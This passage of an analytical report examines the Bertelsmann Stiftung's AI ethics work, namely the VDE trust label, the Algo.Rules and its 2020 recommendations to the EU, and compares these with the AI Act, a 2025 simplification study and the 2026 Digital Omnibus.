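- **Class 2:** the operator discloses the input data to the relevant audience, and others can verify claims about quality.
- **Class 3:** only decisions that humans can understand are allowed.
- **Class 4:** no AI at all. The example is autonomous weapons.

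Regulators would assign the classes and set the grades each class requires. One possible condition in the paper is that class 2 systems get at least a B for every value. If a regulator put the applicant software in that class, its C for transparency would rule it out until the maker gave applicants more information. If the company hid the software from applicants, the software would move up to class 3, which includes systems used without the knowledge of the people affected.

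The best idea in the paper is to separate the quality of a system from the risk of its use, since the same ranking software can sort clothing advertisements or job applicants. Deciding which answers earn which grade is the hard part, and it remains open. The group calls its examples too sketchy for direct use and leaves the details to negotiation. It also had only a first idea of who should do the grading, with independent assessors for A to D and the manufacturer's own declaration for E to G.

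### Guides, and who used them

The foundation and iRights.Lab published two practical guides in German. The one for developers and managers turns each rule into questions for a team to discuss. It cites a survey by the British organisation Doteveryone in which 78% of developers wanted practical help in thinking about the social effects of their work. It also argues that customers will prefer systems that follow the rules.

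The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* does the same for public authorities. It describes eleven roles, from agency heads to software users, and 22 steps across planning, development and use. Its examples are an Austrian system that estimates unemployed people's job prospects, crime forecasting by the police in North Rhine-Westphalia, and Bobbi, a chatbot of the Berlin city government. Authorities had already built or tested these systems, so the examples illustrate the advice but are not evidence that anyone followed it.

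Web searches turn up no company or authority that reports building a system according to all nine rules. Gundlach told ERGO that companies should ideally base their own principles on the guides, and such indirect use would be hard to trace.

The VDE model's later use is better documented. At its release, the Bertelsmann Stiftung acknowledged that the model's tools still had to be proven in practice. VDE later developed the model into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which could serve as the basis for a trust label on products, according to Adra, a European association for AI, data and robotics. Hallensleben's *Operationalising Trust* (2023) presents an "AI Trust Standard & Label" from April 2022 that uses the model. Hallensleben was first author on the 2020 paper and VDE's head of digitalisation and AI. The OECD's *Catalogue of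 Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists the 2020 framework. Standards experts evidently took the model seriously, but neither the specification nor the catalogue entry shows that any product carries the label.

### Can voluntary rules work?

The Algo.Rules provide for no outside body to check whether an organisation follows them, and no penalty for one that does not. In their preface to the study by Filipović and colleagues, Rohde and Ralph Müller-Eiselt, both on the programme's staff, had complained that existing codes for algorithms were not binding and were "little more than empty claims". They also criticised the lack of an ombuds office to which people could take complaints. The Algo.Rules, which the foundation published six months later, did not create one, and rule 9 directs complaints to the organisation that uses the system. The Algo.Rules therefore lack two of the study's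 important success factors, institutions and sanctions.

The AI Ethics Impact Group raised a related worry, that rules covering only procedures invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Several of the nine rules cover only procedures. The company in the example could train its recruiters, write an impact assessment and open a complaints inbox without changing the ranking. Outside criticism concerns AI ethics principles in general. Stix takes up the common complaint that they rarely make their way into policy-making.

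The programme first responded that the rules were never a substitute for law. Their preamble states that regulations protecting human rights must remain enforceable, and describes the rules as a basis for putting laws into practice. Hustedt also wanted more legal powers and money for oversight bodies and watchdog groups. In June 2020 the foundation submitted the programme's findings to the Commission's consultation on AI regulation.

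By 2022 the team had largely accepted the objection. In *"Ethics of Algorithms" is now "reframe[Tech]"*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote that practitioners often brush algorithmic risks aside, warned of "ethics washing", and called for "concrete and binding efforts" to put principles into practice. It said its voluntary rules were not sufficient, which is some evidence against Schuler's suspicion that the foundation serves the company. If it had wanted to spare Bertelsmann new legal duties, it would have had every reason to present those rules as sufficient.

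## What did the foundation ask of EU lawmakers on AI, and what became law?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung set out its demands most fully in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. That February, the Commission had published a White Paper on AI, a discussion document with ideas for a future law, and invited comments. The foundation's Ethics of Algorithms team replied with *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust* (2020), a short paper that makes twelve recommendations.

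### The twelve recommendations

Recommendations 1 to 3 concern the scope of the law. The foundation wanted it to cover systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data, because a system's effect depends on more than its technology. A simple program can change people's lives, while a sophisticated one that checks quality on a production line may not affect the public. The foundation still wanted some extra duties for machine learning, such as documenting changes to the code.

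The second recommendation is to replace the White Paper's test for high-risk AI with the Krafft and Zweig risk matrix, and to have organisations whose systems fall into the high classes assess those systems' effects. The White Paper would have treated a use of AI as high-risk mainly when both the sector, such as health care or transport, and the particular use were risky. The foundation objected that a list of sectors would miss harmful uses elsewhere. The third recommendation is that regulation should also cover the aims, data and working practices around the software.

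Recommendations 4 to 7 deal with existing law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. For the foundation, the law professor Mario Martini examined five uses of algorithms and found that the GDPR often sets relevant limits but leaves a gap where software only prepares a human's decision. An employer could use the applicant-ranking software described earlier and argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a recruiter makes the final choice. The foundation wanted the EU to close this gap (4). It also wanted the people affected to receive an explanation of each decision and a way to have it legally examined (5), and clearer rules on whether the producer or the user of a system is liable (6). It suggested shifting the burden of proof to the vendor, as discrimination law already shifts it to the respondent (7). A company that lobbies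 for light duties would be unlikely to want its foundation to ask for these changes.

The foundation presents the last five recommendations as measures beyond the legal framework:

- **Oversight (8):** money and expertise for regulators and watchdog groups, forums where regulators meet, and ways for affected communities to report harm, since testing a single algorithm can't reveal how several systems interact.
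- **Labelling (9):** the graded ethics label from the project with VDE, so that buyers can compare products.
- **Public procurement (10):** vendors to government give up trade secrecy where it would block an audit, and a public register lists the important systems that authorities use.
- **Competence (11):** training for officials, executives and citizens, though not as a way of shifting responsibility onto the people affected.
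- **Diversity (12):** support for nonprofit developers and data sharing, because a few big companies hold most of the data and talent.

Most of these need money or guidance more than legislation. The tenth is an exception because it would change EU procurement rules, and a compulsory register would need a legal basis.

### How the demands compare with the law

| Demand in 2020 | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
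|---|---|---|
| Cover rule-based systems (1) | Largely: Article 3(1) and Annex I include logic-based and statistical methods | Partly: under Article 3(1) a system must "infer"; recital 12 leaves out rules written only by people |
| Four or five risk classes (2) | Partly: bans (Article 5), listed high-risk uses (Article 6, Annex III), disclosure duties (Article 52) | Partly: the same structure (Articles 5, 6 and 50, Annex III) |
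| Impact assessments for high-risk uses (2) | No separate duty; providers manage risks (Article 9) | Partly: Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some credit and insurance uses |
| Explanations for people affected (5) | No; Article 13 informs only the organisation using the system | Largely: Articles 26(11) and 86, for most uses listed in Annex III |
| Burden of proof on the vendor (7) | No | No |
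| Graded ethics label (9) | No; pass-or-fail CE marking (Article 49) | No; CE marking (Article 48) |
| Register of public-sector systems (10) | Partly: providers register high-risk systems (Articles 51 and 60) | Largely, for high-risk systems: public bodies also register their use (Articles 49 and 71) |
| Competence-building (11) | No general duty | Largely, for staff: Article 4 requires AI literacy |

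The Commission's 2021 proposal nearly met the first demand, but the final Act moved further from it. The proposal listed "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" beside machine learning, which would have covered many rule-based systems. The final Act instead defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Under Recital 12, this definition excludes systems that merely execute rules defined solely by people. A recital isn't binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

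Suppose the company in the earlier example replaces its trained software with a points scheme. Its managers award ten points for a relevant degree and five for each year of experience, and recruiters read the 200 highest-scoring applications. The scheme would almost certainly fall outside the AI Act, although the company would still reject 1,800 applicants without reading their applications. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply. The AI Act would also apply if the company used an expert system that draws its own inferences from encoded knowledge, because such systems are included under recital 12.

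The Act's heavy duties depend on what a system is used for, so a broad definition of AI would have imposed them on spreadsheets used to decide who gets a job, but not on most others. The usual defence of the narrower definition, that a broad one would turn ordinary software into AI, is therefore a weak reason for excluding the points scheme.

The foundation got much of what it wanted on the GDPR gap through Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human makes the decision. It had less success on liability. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but later withdrew it.

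### The negotiations, 2021 to early 2024

Lawmakers narrowed the definition during the negotiations, so supporters of a broad one needed to speak up then. Apart from the general appeals of 2022 and the Commission meeting of December 2023, the public record from those years contains little from the foundation. It includes no list of amendments, and no statement by Carla Hustedt, Julia Gundlach or their colleagues on a particular article, that could be compared with successive drafts. The foundation may well have said more at events, in joint letters or to officials whose meetings the Commission did not publish.

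The foundation's earlier position on the definition of AI was close to that of the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, which also studies automated decisions regardless of the technique behind them. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in 2021 that the Commission's definition was too broad, and the final text is closer to Bitkom's view.

In its 2020 paper, the foundation asked for a ban on the most dangerous class of uses but did not mention facial recognition, which became one of the most disputed parts of the Act. AlgorithmWatch wanted a ban on face recognition that amounts to mass surveillance, and its joint report with the foundation, *Automating Society* (October 2020), included that demand.

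### The 2025 study on simplification

In November 2025, the foundation returned to the AI Act in detail, publishing a study it had commissioned on how to simplify the law, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025). Jana Costas led the empirical part, and Philipp Hacker and Robert Kilian wrote the legal proposals. The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, mostly by video and lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose interviewees, including some from SAP, BMW, the bank N26, small AI firms and civil society groups, to represent different sectors and interests. Two researchers then coded the transcripts, grouping similar statements into themes.

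Interviewing people is a reasonable way to find out what problems they have with a law, but interviews with 15 chosen people can't show how common those problems are. Most interviewees supported the Act's aims. Companies complained of duplicated paperwork, unclear risk categories and missing technical standards. N26 estimated that one of the Act's assessments overlaps by about 90% with existing German banking rules.

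The proposals are less closely tied to the interviews than the subtitle, "An Evidence-based Study", suggests. According to a footnote, they also draw on the authors' professional experience and may diverge from the findings. Interviewees generally preferred refining the Act to reopening it, yet the study addresses 14 of its 15 short-term proposals to EU lawmakers.

Hacker and colleagues insist that simplification means clarification, not deregulation. Several of their proposals would clarify the law or make it stricter. They want to ban police from identifying people by their faces in recorded footage of public places, with narrow exceptions, because recording a demonstration and searching the footage days later has much the same effect as live surveillance. They want the duty to label AI-generated content to start earlier, in February 2026. They also reject a blanket exemption for small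 companies, because a discriminatory hiring tool does the same damage whatever the size of the company that makes it.

Some of the study's proposed changes are sensible corrections. The Act requires "accuracy", but a medical system that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate if 1% of patients are ill. The study's wording would instead require "appropriate performance", measured in a way that suits the use.

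Other proposals are harder to reconcile with the claim:

- **Monitoring:** the study would delete duties on organisations to monitor the high-risk systems they use where tort law, the law of compensation for harm, already requires it. It concedes that tort law has no public enforcement apparatus, so much would depend on victims going to court.
- **Credit and insurance:** it would take both off the high-risk list, or else let firms rely more on existing financial rules. Removal would also end the Act's right to an explanation for those uses unless other laws replaced it. In 2020 the foundation had named credit agencies as an example of users that need closer scrutiny.
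- **Employment:** it would move AI at work into a separate directive. The summary table has employment leave the high-risk list once that directive "is initiated", which could be years before it protects anyone.

The study can fairly be described as combining clarification with some deregulation and relying on later laws to fill the gaps. In *Simplifying with Responsibility*, its own summary of the study, the Bertelsmann Stiftung endorses more sector-specific rules and says that simplification doesn't mean reducing protection.

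Civil society interviewees had already warned about this. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, told the researchers that "simplification" is often a cover for dismantling regulation. He and Michael Kolain, of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, also opposed a general delay. Bering argued that authorities would be lenient at first anyway, whereas a formal pause would stop them from pursuing even deliberate and serious violations. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless found Bitkom's call for a 24-month postponement justified. They suggested either applying the high-risk rules from August 2027 and enforcing them from August 2028, or temporarily pausing enforcement for small companies.

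Their main reason for a delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. This proved correct, as the European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that only one of the harmonised standards had been published. A delay also suits Bertelsmann SE, which wants longer transition periods, but so many companies wanted one that the overlap is poor evidence that Bertelsmann SE steered the study.

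### The German AI Association's part

The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), a trade body with about 590 member companies, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. KI Bundesverband's *Veröffentlichung der Studie “Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), the press release for the launch, lists Kilian as a board member. Kilian, one of the two people who wrote the legal proposals, therefore helped run a lobby group with a direct interest in them. This is a good reason not to treat the study as independent, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

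The German AI Association (2026) used the study in its March 2026 statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the part of the simplification package that amends the AI Act. It cites two interviews as evidence of heavy burdens and calls them "representative, not exceptional", but a sample of 15 can't support that claim. The association also attributes a complaint about roughly a thousand pages of rules to a legal technology firm. In the published study, the complaint comes from the head of research at Empion, a recruitment technology company, who says the AI Act itself is about that long, though it fills 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal.

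The statement also cites "independent empirical research" in support of keeping the AI literacy duty while exempting administrative staff. It names no source, but the exemption closely resembles one in the study that comes from the legal authors' analysis. If the statement is referring to that study, the research is not independent.

The association opposed part of the study's programme, however. Hacker and colleagues wanted to remove AI in products such as medical devices and machinery from the Act's direct scope. Lawmakers would have until August 2028 to update the safety laws for each product, or the Act would apply again. The association argued that under this plan, small firms selling in several sectors would face different rules in each.

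### What became of the Omnibus

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, six days before the study came out. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026 but, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, disagreed over how to treat regulated products. The European Parliament gave final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports.

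| Issue | Study, November 2025 | German AI Association, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Apply from August 2027, enforce from August 2028 | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Move all to sector laws | Keep in the Act's direct scope, from 2 August 2028 | Machinery moves to sector law; the remaining rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
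| Labelling AI-generated content | Bring forward to February 2026 | Six months' grace for existing systems | From 2 August 2026; some existing systems have until 2 December |

The new law also bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. On machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendments, quotes the official reason that applying two laws together might lead to overlaps. The study made the same argument, but lawmakers accepted it for only one kind of product.

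Unlike critics who think the Omnibus changes went too far, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the EU has only bought itself time and left an over-demanding law in place. She is criticising the Omnibus, not the foundation's study.

### What would count as evidence of influence

A match between a demand and a law does not prove influence, as the Omnibus dates show. The German AI Association asked for 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and lawmakers chose those dates. The Commission had already proposed both as final deadlines four months before the association's statement, so the association can at most have helped turn them into fixed dates.

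The same caution applies to the foundation's 2020 paper. Article 7 of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider before it adds a high-risk use. Since the 2021 proposal, the list has included the intensity of the potential harm and how far people depend on the outcome, which closely resemble the two axes of the Krafft and Zweig matrix. The paper may have influenced the list, but the Commission could also have taken the idea from one of the 1,215 contributions to its White Paper consultation, or from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had already proposed a five-level risk scheme in 2019. It could also have arrived at the idea alone, since severity and dependence are fairly obvious criteria.

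Showing that the foundation influenced the law would require evidence of how the text was written. The best evidence would be a draft that changed after lawmakers received the foundation's proposal, together with an email, footnote or official's account linking the change to the proposal. Distinctive wording shared by the two texts would also help, because two organisations seldom invent the same unusual phrase. A published record of a meeting would show only that the foundation had access, and would be weak evidence of influence if the text was already settled. It would also matter whether lawmakers had previously leaned the other way, because the foundation would not have changed the outcome if they already agreed with it.

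A mismatch between a demand and the final law doesn't prove failure either. The demand might have done worse without its supporters, and lobbying sometimes works by blocking an amendment, which the final law doesn't show. Testing for this would require the negotiators' internal drafts and recollections, which are much harder to obtain than the published texts.
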